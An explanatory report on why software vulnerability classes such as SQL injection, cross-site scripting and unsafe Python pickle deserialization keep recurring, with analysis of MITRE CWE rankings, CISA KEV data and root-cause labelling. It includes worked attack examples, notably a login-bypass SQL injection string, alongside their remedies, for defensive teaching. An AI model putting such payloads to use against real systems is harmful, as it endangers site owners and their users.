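# Why known software vulnerability classes keep recurring, and what this means for AI safety lessons

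## What is a vulnerability class, and how do the best-known ones work?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker read, change or destroy something the program's owner meant to protect. Some vulnerabilities are unique to one product, but many come from the same few mistakes, made by programmers at different firms working in different languages. The causes of several of these mistakes, and their remedies, have been public since about the turn of the century, yet firms still ship software that contains them. The explanation lies largely in how knowledge spreads between organisations, which is relevant to AI labs (the organisations that train advanced general-purpose AI models) because they have failures of their own to learn from.

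If the search page of an online shop lets a visitor tamper with the shop's database, the shop has a vulnerability in one product, which it can repair quickly. The vulnerability class is the habit of building database queries in a way that allows such tampering, and it persists after the shop's repair. Security catalogues call a class a "weakness". Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a vulnerability exists when a particular product contains at least one weakness that an attacker can exploit.

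Three public records follow this division. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a register that gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own identifier, such as CVE-2004-2761. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), which the American non-profit MITRE runs, is a catalogue of the classes. MITRE's *CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks the classes behind a year's CVE records. KEV (Known Exploited Vulnerabilities) is a list, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. The shop's flaw could appear in all three, with its own CVE number, a CWE number shared with thousands of other flaws, and a KEV entry if somebody broke in through it.

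### SQL injection

Most websites keep their data in a database, and their programs put questions to it in SQL, a language made of ordinary text. Take a login page that asks for a name and a password. A programmer in a hurry builds the query by joining strings:

```
"SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name
    + "' AND password = '" + password + "'"
```

(A competent site stores passwords only in scrambled form, but that makes no difference to the flaw.) When Alice types `alice` and `tulip`, the database receives this:

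```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' AND password = 'tulip'
```

The database looks for a row that meets both conditions, and if it finds one, the site lets Alice in. Only the single quotes mark where Alice's data begins and ends.

Now somebody else types `alice' --` into the name box and any word at all into the password box:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' --' AND password = 'anything'
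```

The visitor's quote mark closes the string early. Two hyphens start a comment in SQL, so the database ignores everything after them, including the password check. The remaining query selects the row whose name is `alice`. The database returns that row, and the visitor is logged in as Alice. The database correctly ran a valid query that differed from the one the programmer intended.

With bound parameters, the programmer writes the query with placeholders:

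```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?
```

The program first sends this text to the database without the name or password. The database parses it and fixes the query's structure as two comparisons joined by AND, each with a gap for a value. The program then sends the name and password separately. The database treats the input `alice' --` as a string of nine characters, compares it with the names in its table, and finds no such user. The visitor cannot change the query's meaning, because the database parsed the query before the value arrived and nothing parses the value as SQL afterwards.

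The guarantee covers only values passed through placeholders. A placeholder can't stand for a table name or a keyword, so a programmer who wants those to vary has to pick them from a fixed list. Placeholders also don't protect against user input that the programmer has already joined into the rest of the query.

An older remedy is escaping, which means rewriting the special characters in a piece of data so that the receiving language takes them literally. Inside an SQL string, two single quotes in a row stand for one quote character, so a program that doubles every quote stops visitors from closing the string. In *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, published in the hacker magazine Phrack, the pseudonymous researcher rain.forest.puppy (1998) showed that doubling quotes is not always enough. One of Microsoft's template formats for database pages doubled them automatically but was still vulnerable,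 because numbers in SQL have no quotes around them. When a page asked for a telephone number, a visitor could type the number followed by another command.

The article also explains how to prevent the flaw. Developers should double any quote marks in text, check that numbers contain only digits and, "best of all", stop writing raw SQL into web applications and instead pass the user's input as parameters to queries stored on the server. According to rain.forest.puppy, a colleague had already told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft answered that there was no problem. The article doesn't use the name "SQL injection". It is hard to establish whether this was the first public description, though *SQL injection*, a 2011 DShield security diary entry, describes it as the earliest its author could remember.

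Thirteen months later, the same researcher showed how the remedy can fail in practice. *How I hacked PacketStorm* (rain forest puppy, 2000) describes an attack on a discussion forum at a well-known security site. The forum ran on a package called wwwthreads, whose developers plainly knew about escaping. In the evaluation copy of their code, the script that updates a user's profile passes twenty values through a quoting function. It leaves out four others, all numbers, including the one that sets the order in which posts appear. The corresponding field on the live site was enough for rain forest puppy to become an administrator of the forum, with access to some 800 scrambled passwords.

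### Cross-site scripting

A web page is also text in a language, HTML, which mixes the words for the reader with markup in angle brackets. Part of that markup can be a program, usually in JavaScript, which the reader's browser runs. A news site might store readers' comments and insert each one into the page between a `<p>` and a `</p>`. If a commenter submits a script element, the browser of every later reader will run it. The browser cannot distinguish the commenter's script from the site's own, so it runs the script with the site's privileges. The script can then read what the reader sees on the site and act under the reader's login. This is called cross-site scripting, or XSS. The victim is another user and not the server, which is why some people would say that the danger is not immediately obvious, as Christey (2007) concedes in *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities*.

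Escaping also works here. The site replaces each `<` in the comment with `&lt;`, which a browser displays as a less-than sign without starting a tag. When the comment sits between two paragraph tags, replacing `<` and `&` is enough.

An escaping routine that is right for a comment shown in a paragraph can be wrong elsewhere on the page. Suppose the site also puts the comment into an editing box, as `<input value="...">`. A double quote ends the data there, so a comment with no angle brackets can close the value and add a new attribute to the tag, including one that contains code.

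HTML escaping alone does not make links safe. A commenter may supply a web address, which the site places in `<a href="...">`. If the address begins with `javascript:`, the browser runs the rest as a program when somebody clicks the link. Such an address can be written without any characters that are special in HTML, so even perfect escaping leaves it unchanged. The site also has to check what kind of address it is.

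Escaping text for HTML is not always enough. For example, a button's markup might read `onclick="greet('NAME')"`, with the site replacing `NAME` with a user's name. HTML escaping turns a single quote in the name into `&#39;`. But the browser first reads the markup as HTML, which decodes `&#39;` back into a quote, and then passes the result to the JavaScript interpreter, where that quote ends the string. The programmer must therefore escape the name for JavaScript first and then for HTML. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and use JavaScript escaping in an HTML paragraph. JavaScript escapes a quote by putting a backslash before it, but a backslash has no special meaning in HTML and simply appears on the page.

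So "escape user input" is incomplete advice. The same comment may need three different treatments in three places on one page, and a program can choose the right one only when it writes the comment into a particular place.

CERT/CC, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gave official notice of the problem on 2 February 2000 in *CERT Advisory CA-2000-02 Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests* (2000), issued jointly with four US government bodies. The advisory attributed the problem to servers that generate pages from input they have not validated. One of its examples, a message-board link with a script hidden in the link tag, was close to the comment field above. MCPmag's *When HTML Attacks!* (2000) repeated that example the next day. CERT/CC published the remedy almost at once in a guide for programmers, *Understanding Malicious Content Mitigation for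 Web Developers*. By 4 February, Webster (2000), in *CERT.org*, was quoting the guide's advice to check inserted data for special characters such as `<`.

Slemko, who posted a notice of the advisory that month, gave "Cross Site Scripting" as the common term but added that it was not entirely accurate. Two days after the advisory, Hollebeek (2000) wrote *recent 'cross site scripting' CERT advisory* to correct the press coverage, and the first misconception on the list was that this was a single bug rather than a class of them.

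### Unsafe deserialization

A running program holds much of its data as objects, which are structures in memory that combine values with the code that works on them. To save an object or send it elsewhere, the program turns it into a series of bytes (serialization), and the program that reads those bytes rebuilds the object (deserialization). Python's standard pickle module does both. It appeals to programmers because, as Batchelder notes in *Pickle’s nine flaws*, it handles arbitrary Python objects without needing a description of their layout in advance.

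The pickle module can do this because the bytes are instructions for building the object. *"Executable documentation" for the pickle module*, a set of comments in Python's source code, describes a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". The machine carries out a list of simple commands in order, stacking up pieces and combining them until the finished object is left. Numbers, text and lists have their own commands. The module has no built-in way to build an object of a programmer's own design, so the format allows the bytes to name a function and supply its arguments. Unpickling calls that function, as van Rossum and Peters (2003) explain in *PEP 307*, a Python design document.

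Whoever wrote the bytes chose the function, which might construct a calendar entry or delete files.

JSON, a plain text format, has no such provision. It can express numbers, text, true and false, an empty value, lists, and sets of named fields:

```
{"name": "alice", "theme": "dark"}
```

JSON has no way to express "call this function". A hostile sender can put a false name or an absurd theme in the fields, but the standard parser returns only fields and their values, and the receiving program's own code determines what to build from them. This takes some extra work, since the programmer must write the code that turns fields into objects. Because this approach limits what a sender can do, *pyscg-0023*, a coding guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), recommends text formats such as JSON or YAML over pickle. YAML still requires some care, because certain loaders can also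 construct arbitrary objects.

A program that reads JSON still has to check the contents before it does anything risky with them, but unpickling can do damage before it returns anything to check. Paul Rubin made this point in a comment on *Security review of pickle/marshal docs* (Peters, 2001), an entry in Python's public bug tracker. Peters had opened the entry on 16 October 2001 to record Rubin's complaint that the manual did not make the dangers of pickle clear. Rubin concluded that programs should never unpickle untrusted strings, except perhaps inside a restricted environment.

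The cause and the remedy thus became public together, but the remedy was mostly a rule against unpickling untrusted data. Barry Warsaw, one of Python's developers, observed in the same discussion that the language had no built-in safe way to deserialize such data, and asked how people were supposed to do it. Pyro, a library for calling functions on other machines, was already unpickling data it received over the network. Python's own Cookie module by default unpickled the cookies that browsers sent back, even though its documentation told programmers to avoid the classes that did this.

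The developers then disagreed about whether the problem was a bug or a missing feature. Rubin considered it a bug in the code, since sending objects over a network is an obvious thing to want and the manual had encouraged it. Jeremy Hylton replied that nobody had designed pickle to load data from untrusted sources, so Rubin was asking for a new feature. Hylton's view mostly prevailed. Warsaw rewrote the documentation within a month. The new page, Python's *Security*, said that unpickling a string of dubious origin is "never a good idea" and called the Cookie default "a huge security hole". In 2003 van Rossum and Peters went further and removed pickle's partial safety checks. They argued that nobody had ever audited the checks, and that users were better off knowing a protocol was insecure than trusting one that nobody had examined.

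That is a defensible choice, but it makes safety depend entirely on users heeding a sentence in the documentation. The current manual page for Python's *pickle* still has the warning at the top. In 2013, a dozen years after Rubin's complaint, a user filed a bug report titled *Tutorial recommends pickle module without any warning of insecurity*. It referred to Python's own tutorial for beginners, which even mentioned sending pickled data to other machines.

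### Data treated as instructions

In all three flaws, a program takes in outside data and an interpreter later treats it as instructions. The interpreter is a database in SQL injection, a browser in XSS and the pickle machine in unsafe deserialization. In 2000, rain forest puppy traced the problem to programs converting data into readable text for another program to parse, which makes it "hard to determine" which part is commands and which is data.

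Christoph Kern, a security engineer at Google, gave a more general version on an OpenSSF podcast in 2024. Programmers access databases and browsers through functions that accept any string and interpret it in some language. The programmer has to assemble that string safely, and in a large application has to do so hundreds of times. Eventually somebody forgets, or applies a rule meant for a different context. Kern was speaking of SQL injection and XSS, and the four unquoted numbers in wwwthreads fit his description.

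Pickle fits this pattern less well, so knowing the common cause of these flaws isn't enough to fix all three. When programmers build a query or a web page, they know which part is data, but that information is lost when the strings are joined. Bound parameters preserve the boundary between data and code, and escaping marks it. A pickle has no such boundary because every byte is part of a program. There is nothing to escape, so a developer who must accept data from untrusted sources needs another format.

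### Three things called recurrence

When people complain that old vulnerabilities keep coming back, they may mean any of three things.

A fixed bug can return in the same product if someone rewrites a module and drops the check that an earlier programmer added, or if the original fix was incomplete. In 2007 Christey, who worked on CVE at MITRE, drew on more than 25,000 recorded vulnerabilities to describe incomplete fixes as a regular stage in the life of a product. Developers rush out a patch for the one input that a researcher reported, while closely related inputs remain exploitable. Variants then get past a filter that catches only the most common form of the attack.

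A flaw can also spread through code reuse. When one team writes a vulnerable function and other teams copy it or build on the library that contains it, their products can end up with a flaw they didn't write. Flaws in deserialization code have also spread this way.

A programmer can also make the same mistake independently, without sharing any code, by joining strings into a query as others did in 1998. This kind of recurrence is the most relevant to whether a published lesson reached the people who needed it, but a mistake counts only if it came after the lesson was published. Pyro was unpickling network data before Rubin's warning, so that case is part of the class's discovery, while a program that does so today is a recurrence. Christey makes a similar allowance when defining "unforgivable" vulnerabilities. Flaws in format strings (templates for printed text) were well known by 2007, but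 in 2001 they were rare enough that a developer could be excused for not having heard of them.

CVE records can partly separate the three, because the rules for assigning identifiers depend on where a flaw came from. The CVE Program requires a single identifier for products that are vulnerable because they share the same code, while products that don't share the code should each get their own. One identifier covering many products is therefore good evidence of a common origin, either in shared code or in a function or specification that nobody could have used safely. If a function can be used safely but developers missed how, each vulnerable product gets a separate identifier. For example, each program that unpickles untrusted data counts as a new vulnerability, but pickle itself doesn't count as one.

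Separate identifiers don't prove that mistakes were made independently. When the people assigning identifiers are unsure whether two products share code, under the rules they should use separate ones, so some separate identifiers will reflect undetected copying. Identifiers are even less clear for returning bugs, because the assigner can decide whether what an incomplete fix leaves behind gets a new identifier or keeps the old one. Changes to the rules also don't apply to identifiers already assigned, so comparisons between decades need caution. Adding the CWE label doesn't help, because it identifies only the kind of mistake, which is the same whether the bug was copied, newly made or left by an incomplete fix.

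An investigator needs the source code to do better. A product's version history can show that somebody undid an earlier fix, and matching code in two products suggests copying. If neither turns up, the most likely explanation is a new mistake, although two programmers may still have followed the same bad tutorial.

Code alone doesn't show whether a programmer was unaware of a security rule or knew it and missed a place to apply it. Christey takes an easily found flaw of a well-documented class as a strong sign that the developer lacked security awareness, and sometimes it surely is. But Kern's explanation, that people who know the rule will miss one place in several hundred, would account for the same flaw. The remedy depends on the cause. A course might help someone who has never heard of SQL injection, but the developers of wwwthreads needed something else, because they had quoted twenty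 fields out of twenty-four.

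## How often do old vulnerability classes recur?

The closest thing to a register of repeated software mistakes is a yearly ranking that MITRE makes by counting the CWE labels on new CVE records. The latest edition, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), came out in December 2025, and MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) listed no successor as of the end of October 2026. The 2025 edition ranks XSS first, SQL injection second, cross-site request forgery third, and unsafe deserialization fifteenth. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in.

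Joe Jarzombek (2025) wrote in a mailing list post that five of the 25 classes on the 2025 list had also been on the original 2009 list: XSS, SQL injection, request forgery, improper input validation and OS command injection (outside input that changes a command the program sends to the operating system). The comparison is rough, because the 2009 list was based on a consensus of researchers rather than a scoring system, but these five classes were still listed after sixteen years of publicity.

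### How MITRE calculates the ranking

For the 2025 list, MITRE's team started from 39,080 CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the formula, which in words is:

```
frequency = (records in this class - fewest in any class)
            / (most in any class - fewest in any class)

severity  = (average severity of this class - lowest severity)
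            / (highest severity - lowest severity)

score     = frequency x severity x 100
```

The severity figures come from CVSS, a standard scale that runs from 0 to 10. Suppose the most common class has 5,001 records and the rarest has one. A class with 501 records and a scaled severity of 0.9 scores 9, while the most common class scores 50 with a scaled severity of only 0.5. Record counts vary much more between classes than average severities do, so the ranking mostly follows the number of records.

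The score doesn't account for whether anyone has used a flaw in an attack. Jarzombek objected to this, pointing out that seven of the 25 classes had no entries in KEV, and he wanted MITRE to explain why they were included. His complaint is fair, because the formula comes closer to finding the most reported weaknesses than the "most dangerous" ones, as MITRE calls them.

In 2025 MITRE also changed its method, counting the more specific labels without converting them to broader ones. CWE arranges its 900-odd classes in a tree that runs from the abstract to the specific. In earlier years, the team used a simplified set of 130 classes. It replaced any label outside the set with its nearest ancestor in the set, and dropped the label if it had none.

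MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that CWE-269, which covers badly managed privileges, fell off the list, with 219 records under the new method instead of the 633 it would have had under the old one. Four classes that MITRE had not ranked before joined the list. Three of them are kinds of buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Programmers had been making that mistake for decades, but MITRE had been filing it under broader headings.

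### Reported flaws and exploited flaws

MITRE also applied the formula to exploited vulnerabilities alone, using the 182 records from roughly the same twelve months that had been added to KEV by January 2026. The results, published in *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights*, look quite different.

| Class | What goes wrong | Rank among reported flaws | Rank among exploited flaws | KEV entries |
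|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSS | Outside input runs as code in another person's web page | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| SQL injection | Outside input changes a database query | 2 | Not in top ten | 4 |
| Cross-site request forgery | A hostile page sends requests under a visitor's login | 3 | Not in top ten | 0 |
| Missing authorization | The program does not check what a user may do | 4 | Not in top ten | 0 |
| Out-of-bounds write | The program writes outside a block of memory | 5 | 3 | 12 |
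| Path traversal | A file name in the input leads outside the intended folder | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Use after free | The program keeps using memory it has released | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| OS command injection | Outside input changes an operating-system command | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| Unsafe deserialization | Rebuilding objects from outside data runs the sender's code | 15 | 5 | 11 |
| Missing authentication | The program performs a critical function without asking who the user is | 21 | 4 | 11 |

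Exploitation is rare on these figures, at 182 out of 39,080, or less than half of one per cent. It is rarer still for XSS, at seven out of more than 3,000, or less than a quarter of one per cent. The XSS total must be above 3,000 because the number of records rose by more than that in a year.

MITRE offers several explanations for the mismatch. Code scanners find some classes easily, which inflates their report counts. Attackers prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and give them a lot, such as the ability to run their own code. OS command injection can give them control of a server, whereas XSS usually gives them one visitor's session at a time.

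Some attacks are also hard to detect. Jarzombek could not work out why request forgery had no KEV entries, but MITRE's later analysis suggests a reason. The victim receives the malicious link outside the affected product's network, and the request that then arrives is well formed and comes from an authorised user, so a defender monitoring traffic may notice nothing. The lack of KEV entries therefore doesn't show that nobody uses request forgery.

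KEV is incomplete in other ways. *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security* (Gale, 2026) compares it with a catalogue kept by the security company VulnCheck, which found evidence of exploitation for 884 vulnerabilities in 2025. CISA added 245 to KEV that year. Gale writes for Oligo, which has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells tools for catching attacks that such lists miss, but the gap is wide. It is safer to read the KEV column as a minimum.

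The exploited flaws are not new either. OS command injection, which tops the exploited list, was also on the 2009 list. It works like SQL injection but targets the operating system's command interpreter instead of the database. Even if attackers mostly ignore XSS, they do exploit unsafe deserialization, which rises from fifteenth to fifth when MITRE counts only exploited flaws.

### "Unforgivable" and "stubborn" weaknesses

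Jarzombek also asked at what point the presence of one of these five classes in a product amounts to negligence. Christey had proposed a way of deciding in 2007. The paper on "unforgivable" vulnerabilities has five tests:

- Was this class of flaw already well known?
- Had somebody documented it where developers could find it?
- Was the place to attack obvious?
- Was the attack simple?
- Could somebody find the flaw within about five minutes?

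Christey's tests for unforgivable vulnerabilities apply to a particular vulnerability. Calling a whole class unforgivable stretches them, since most classes contain both blunders and subtle mistakes. In SQL injection, for example, a login box that a single quote mark can break is unforgivable by every test. The numeric field in wwwthreads is a harder case, even by today's standards, because an attacker had to hunt for it among fields that were safe.

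CISA nevertheless applied the idea to classes in its *Vulnerability Review* of August 2026, which covers the US government's fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* that CISA found most compromises in the period came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for known flaws. Three of the ten most common classes would have counted as unforgivable in 2007, and 41.5% of KEV entries involved weaknesses that MITRE calls "stubborn".

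Lagonsin (2026), in *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits*, applies the 41.5% figure to weaknesses that people had described as "unforgivable" nearly two decades ago, confusing them with "stubborn" ones. MITRE's *Stubborn Weaknesses in the CWE Top 25* (2023) defines stubborn weaknesses as the fifteen classes that appeared on every list from 2019 to 2023. A class can stay on the list because it is hard to avoid, which is nearly the opposite of unforgivable.

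"Stubborn" is very probably right, because Gale and Zorz both use it and both give the finding about unforgivable classes separately. Lagonsin's wording closely follows a comment by Sachin Kode, a security company executive quoted in the same article, so the mix-up may have started there. CISA's own announcement doesn't show which word is right because it omits the figure, at least in the copy that NASCUS, an association of credit-union supervisors, reposted in its *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*.

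CISA's 41.5% figure is roughly consistent with MITRE's data if the agency was counting stubborn classes, although the two cover different periods. Eleven of the fifteen stubborn classes are on MITRE's 2025 list, and together they account for 83 KEV entries. That is about 46% of the 182 exploited records, or somewhat less if some records carry two labels.

The 41.5% figure is perhaps less alarming than it sounds. MITRE picked out the stubborn classes because they kept scoring highly among reported flaws, so we would expect them to make up a good part of the exploited ones. The figure also depends on how flaws are labelled. A heap overflow is an out-of-bounds write in a particular region of memory, but it has its own CWE number and is not on the stubborn list. Counting its six entries as out-of-bounds writes would raise the rough 46% to 49%, even though the flaws themselves would be the same.

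According to Zorz, CISA attributes the survival of these classes to failures of organisational culture and of its own campaign for safer design. Kode goes further: "This is not a knowledge gap." On this view, firms know how to prevent command injection but ship it anyway because they put speed and new features first. That may well be true of many firms, but the KEV data can't establish it, because a flaw gets the same catalogue entry whether it came from ignorance, haste or a single overlooked call in the code.

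### What a rising count means

It is tempting to conclude that nothing has improved. The 2025 data show over 3,000 more XSS records than the year before and almost 1,000 more for SQL injection. In a retrospective on CWE's two decades, MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* (2026), the organisation itself concedes that "recurring weaknesses remain". But a count of records is the product of several quantities:

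```
records in a class = amount of code
                     x flaws per line
                     x share of flaws that somebody reports
                     x share of reports with the right label
```

Only the second has much to do with whether programmers have learned anything, and the others can easily drown it out.

Take the amount of code. If it grows by 20% a year while flaws per line fall by 10%, the count changes by a factor of 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and so rises by 8%. After ten years of this there is about six times as much code. Each line is roughly a third as likely to contain the flaw, which most people would call a great success, yet the yearly count has more than doubled. For the count merely to hold steady, flaws per line would have to fall by almost 17% every year. (The growth rates are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any set of them.)

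The number of people looking for bugs has also changed. MITRE (2019) based that year's ranking on about 25,000 CVE records from two years, or about 12,500 a year. The 2025 data contain 39,080, about three times that annual figure. More code must account for part of the increase and more searching for another part, but the totals don't show how much each contributed. AI has since added to the searching. When CISA stopped publishing its weekly vulnerability bulletins in September 2026, Geller (2026) described an "AI-fueled avalanche of bug reports" in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*. CISA intended its review as a baseline from before AI-assisted discovery became widespread.

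Gale reports that the records CISA analysed grew from 14,234 in fiscal 2024 to 30,517 in fiscal 2025. At those rates, the twelve months that MITRE studied would have contained about 25,000 records, but MITRE had 39,080. CISA almost certainly counted only some of the records, so part of the apparent doubling could come from changes in which ones it included.

Labelling problems also make the counts less reliable. For the 2025 ranking, MITRE flagged 9,468 records, nearly a quarter of the total, whose labels seemed too vague or possibly wrong, and asked the organisations that had published them to check. It received answers on 26% and reviewed a selection of the rest itself. One prolific publisher had routinely labelled the same flaw with both a specific class and its broader parent, which distorted the results enough that MITRE removed the parent labels. Publishers supplied a CWE label for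 67% of records in the 2025 data, up from 53% a year earlier. But better labelling can itself raise the count for a class, because flaws that previously had no usable label are now counted.

CISA plans to improve the records. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, reports that outside experts were sceptical, partly because the agency had not released the baseline measurements needed to tell whether the plan was working.

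Ranks are no better than counts for tracking a class over time. MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2024) describes another change of method, after which only three classes kept their 2023 positions. Missing authorization rose from 36th in 2019 to 11th in 2023, which MITRE (2023) noted with concern, and then to fourth in 2025. Developers may be forgetting authorization checks more often, but researchers may also have become better at noticing when they are missing, or other classes may have declined.

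A CVE record also shows when a flaw was reported, not when the code was written. An XSS vulnerability disclosed in 2025 may have been in a product since 2005. That still counts as a recurrence, because CERT/CC had published the remedy for XSS five years before the code existed. But the delay makes progress much harder to judge, since old code can keep producing records long after new code has become safer.

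The XSS total also counts a flaw in a plugin that one person wrote for a few hundred websites the same as a flaw in a mail server with millions of users. Small website plugins may well supply a large share of the XSS records, but MITRE's ranking does not separate them from other products. If they do, XSS would rank first more because of thousands of part-time developers with no security team than because of large software firms. The ranking would also hide progress at individual companies, such as Google's near-elimination of some of these classes in its own products.

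The records show that more than twenty-five years after the remedies for XSS and SQL injection became public, people are still finding these flaws by the thousand, and attackers are still using some of them. This evidence isn't enough to conclude that nothing has improved, or that the average programmer has become much more careful.

### Classes that have declined

Some classes do seem to have faded, but the most often cited example, CWE-119, is a poor one because the errors it covered have largely moved to other headings. This broad class for memory errors fell from first place on MITRE's list in 2019 to seventeenth in 2023, which MITRE found encouraging. By then, out-of-bounds write, a more specific kind of memory error, was in first place. MITRE discourages the use of the broad label, and when CWE-119 dropped off the list in 2025, MITRE presented this as a sign of better labelling.

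Integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it, is a more promising candidate for a real decline. It was fourteenth in 2023 and is missing from the 2025 list. MITRE suggests that most of the falls in 2025 came from no longer using the simplified set of 130 classes, but it names integer overflow as one of two exceptions. However, the four newcomers all entered above the bottom six places, so they would have pushed down a class near the end of the list even if its record count had not changed. Integer overflow's absence is therefore at most weak evidence of a real decline.

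Format-string bugs are probably the best candidate for a class that has become rare. C's printing functions fill in the gaps in a template such as `"Hello, %s"`. If a programmer passes a user's text as the template, the user can include directives that read from the program's memory or even write to it. The flaw is neither among the fifteen stubborn classes nor on the 2025 list. Absence from a top 25 doesn't measure how much a class has declined, but a flaw this serious would score highly if it were still common.

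The most likely reason is that compilers can detect the mistake. The safe version, `printf("%s", name)`, has a fixed template, while the unsafe version, `printf(name)`, does not. Compilers such as GCC can detect this from a single line, without knowing where `name` came from, and warn about it. Some C libraries have also restricted the directive that writes to memory, so attackers gain much less from any unsafe line that gets through. Even a programmer who has never heard of format-string attacks sees the warning if it is switched on.

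## What do catalogues, guidelines and training achieve?

Unlike compiler warnings, most security advice reaches only programmers who look it up or take a course, and it helps only if they remember it while writing the code it applies to. The CWE catalogue is one of the largest collections of such advice.

### How CWE is organised

CWE grew out of PLOVER, an earlier MITRE list of vulnerability examples. According to MITRE, the security community then agreed on definitions through a project at NIST, the US standards institute, and the first CWE list came out in 2006. The list has included SQL injection from the beginning, and MITRE's entry for it, *CWE-89*, dates from a draft of July 2006. The first item in the entry's bibliography is rain.forest.puppy's article in Phrack.

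MITRE renamed the entry six times between 2008 and 2010, starting with "SQL Injection" and ending with "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command". The new name is awkward, but MITRE changed it because "SQL injection" describes what an attacker does, and CWE is supposed to list what programmers do wrong.

The catalogue's tree has four levels. From most abstract to most specific, they are pillars, classes, bases and variants. SQL injection sits under the pillar "Improper Neutralization", which MITRE's *CWE-707* defines broadly enough to cover almost any program that passes on structured data without making sure the data is well formed and safe. The general class for injection, MITRE's *CWE-74*, is below that pillar. It covers programs that build a command or record from outside input and fail to handle characters that have a special meaning to whatever component reads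 it next. MITRE's *CWE-943* is a narrower class for query languages, including SQL. CWE-89, a base, covers only SQL.

The variant below it, MITRE's *CWE-564*, concerns Hibernate, a Java library that translates its own query language into SQL. MITRE's CWE-89 entry recommends Hibernate because it can give considerable protection "if used properly". The variant exists because programmers don't always do that. A programmer who joins a visitor's street name into a Hibernate query repeats the mistake described in CWE-89.

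Version 5.0 of the catalogue came out on 28 October 2026. It contains 956 weaknesses, as MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026) reports, and 1,477 entries counting the groupings and views that sort the weaknesses for particular readers. The main change is that entries can now list their "dimensions", the features that distinguish one weakness from another. The pillar has two, a behaviour (neutralization) and what was wrong with it (improper). The class for query languages adds the kind of input (special elements) and what that input interferes with (the logic of a query).

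MITRE also removed the attack's name from the Hibernate entry's title, changing it from "SQL Injection: Hibernate" to "Use of Hibernate with HQL/SQL Query String Containing External Input". The old title was less exact but probably closer to what a programmer would search for, though MITRE kept "HQL Injection" as an alternate term.

A month before the release, MITRE published a report for CWE's twentieth anniversary. In announcing it, MITRE described how the catalogue had grown from an attempt to organise security knowledge into a resource for analysts, developers, toolmakers, standards bodies and teachers. Such wide use is plausible, but about prevention MITRE said only that the knowledge "can be used to help prevent" recurring classes.

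### Root-cause mapping

Someone has to connect the catalogue with real flaws by deciding which CWE entry describes the weakness behind each CVE record, a task MITRE calls root-cause mapping. This is hard because vulnerability reports mostly describe attacks rather than the weaknesses that allow them.

MITRE's *CVE CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* uses an invented product to show how a vulnerability description can mix the underlying mistake with other details. In the example, an "insecure direct object reference" in MyProduct lets an unauthenticated attacker read sensitive data and run commands with full administrator rights. Only the first phrase describes a mistake: the program fetches whatever record a visitor asks for without checking whether the visitor may have it. The word "unauthenticated" describes who can attack, and "administrator rights" describes what the attacker gains. An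 analyst in a hurry could easily see those words and wrongly pick a label about authentication or privileges. In Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026), Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE projects at MITRE, described this confusion as one of the biggest challenges with newcomers.

A label can also be correct but too vague to be useful. The table follows the same branch of the tree and gives MITRE's main advice on each entry, from versions 4.19 to 5.0 of the catalogue.

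| Level | Entry | Main advice on prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | CWE-707, improper neutralization | None |
| Class | CWE-74, injection | Choose technologies without the problem; filter command syntax out of all input |
| Class | CWE-943, injection into data queries | None |
| Base | CWE-89, SQL injection | Use prepared statements or parameterized queries, and don't assemble query strings inside them |
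| Variant | CWE-564, injection through Hibernate | Use prepared statements that bind variables |

("Prepared statements that bind variables" are queries with bound parameters.)

A specific CWE label can help a developer more than a general one. Suppose an online shop receives a report of a flaw in its customer form. If the label is CWE-707, the developer learns only that the program failed to make something safe, which was already clear from the report. If the label is CWE-74, the developer learns to filter the input, but MITRE's example in the CWE-89 entry shows why filtering can fail. A sensible filter would accept the surname O'Reilly, whose apostrophe would still end the SQL string early. If the developer strips out apostrophes, the database records the wrong name. If the label is CWE-89, the developer learns to use bound parameters, which store O'Reilly correctly and stop the attacker.

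MITRE therefore discourages analysts from using either CWE-707 or CWE-74 as a label. It asks them to use bases and variants where they can.

In March 2024, MITRE stated that root-cause mapping "is not done accurately at scale". In 2025, it asked publishers to recheck 9,468 records whose labels it suspected were wrong. According to MITRE, 170 of the 281 publishers replied, correcting or confirming the labels on 2,459 records. The published totals don't separate corrections from confirmations, so they don't show how many labels were wrong.

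Even specialists can disagree about how to classify a flaw. NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), compares its own labels with those of the publishers of vulnerability records. NVD's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026) includes a flaw from 2019 that the security company VulnCheck labelled as XSS and NIST labelled as SQL injection. NIST's stated reason is that more classes applied than VulnCheck had supplied, so both labels may be partly right. Anyone counting XSS flaws would get a different total depending on whose labels they used.

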